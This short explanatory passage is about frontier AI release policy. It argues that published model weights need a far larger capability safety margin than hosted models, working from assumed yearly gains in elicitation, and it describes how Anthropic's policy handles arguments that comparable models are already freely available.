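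Published weights need a much larger safety margin before release than hosted models do. Suppose better elicitation improves models each year as much as a threefold increase in effective compute would. For a hosted model that the developer retests every six months, a margin of 1.7 times covers the improvements between tests. For published weights that people might use for three years, the margin would need to be 27 times. Testers should also try fine-tuning the model, since anyone who downloads it can do the same.

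A smaller margin might be enough if other models with the same abilities will be freely available by then, since the older model would add little to what attackers can do. But every developer could excuse its own release by pointing to the others. Anthropic's policy allows these comparisons, though the company treats them with some suspicion. If such a comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's executives, its board and an oversight trust must all approve the risk report.
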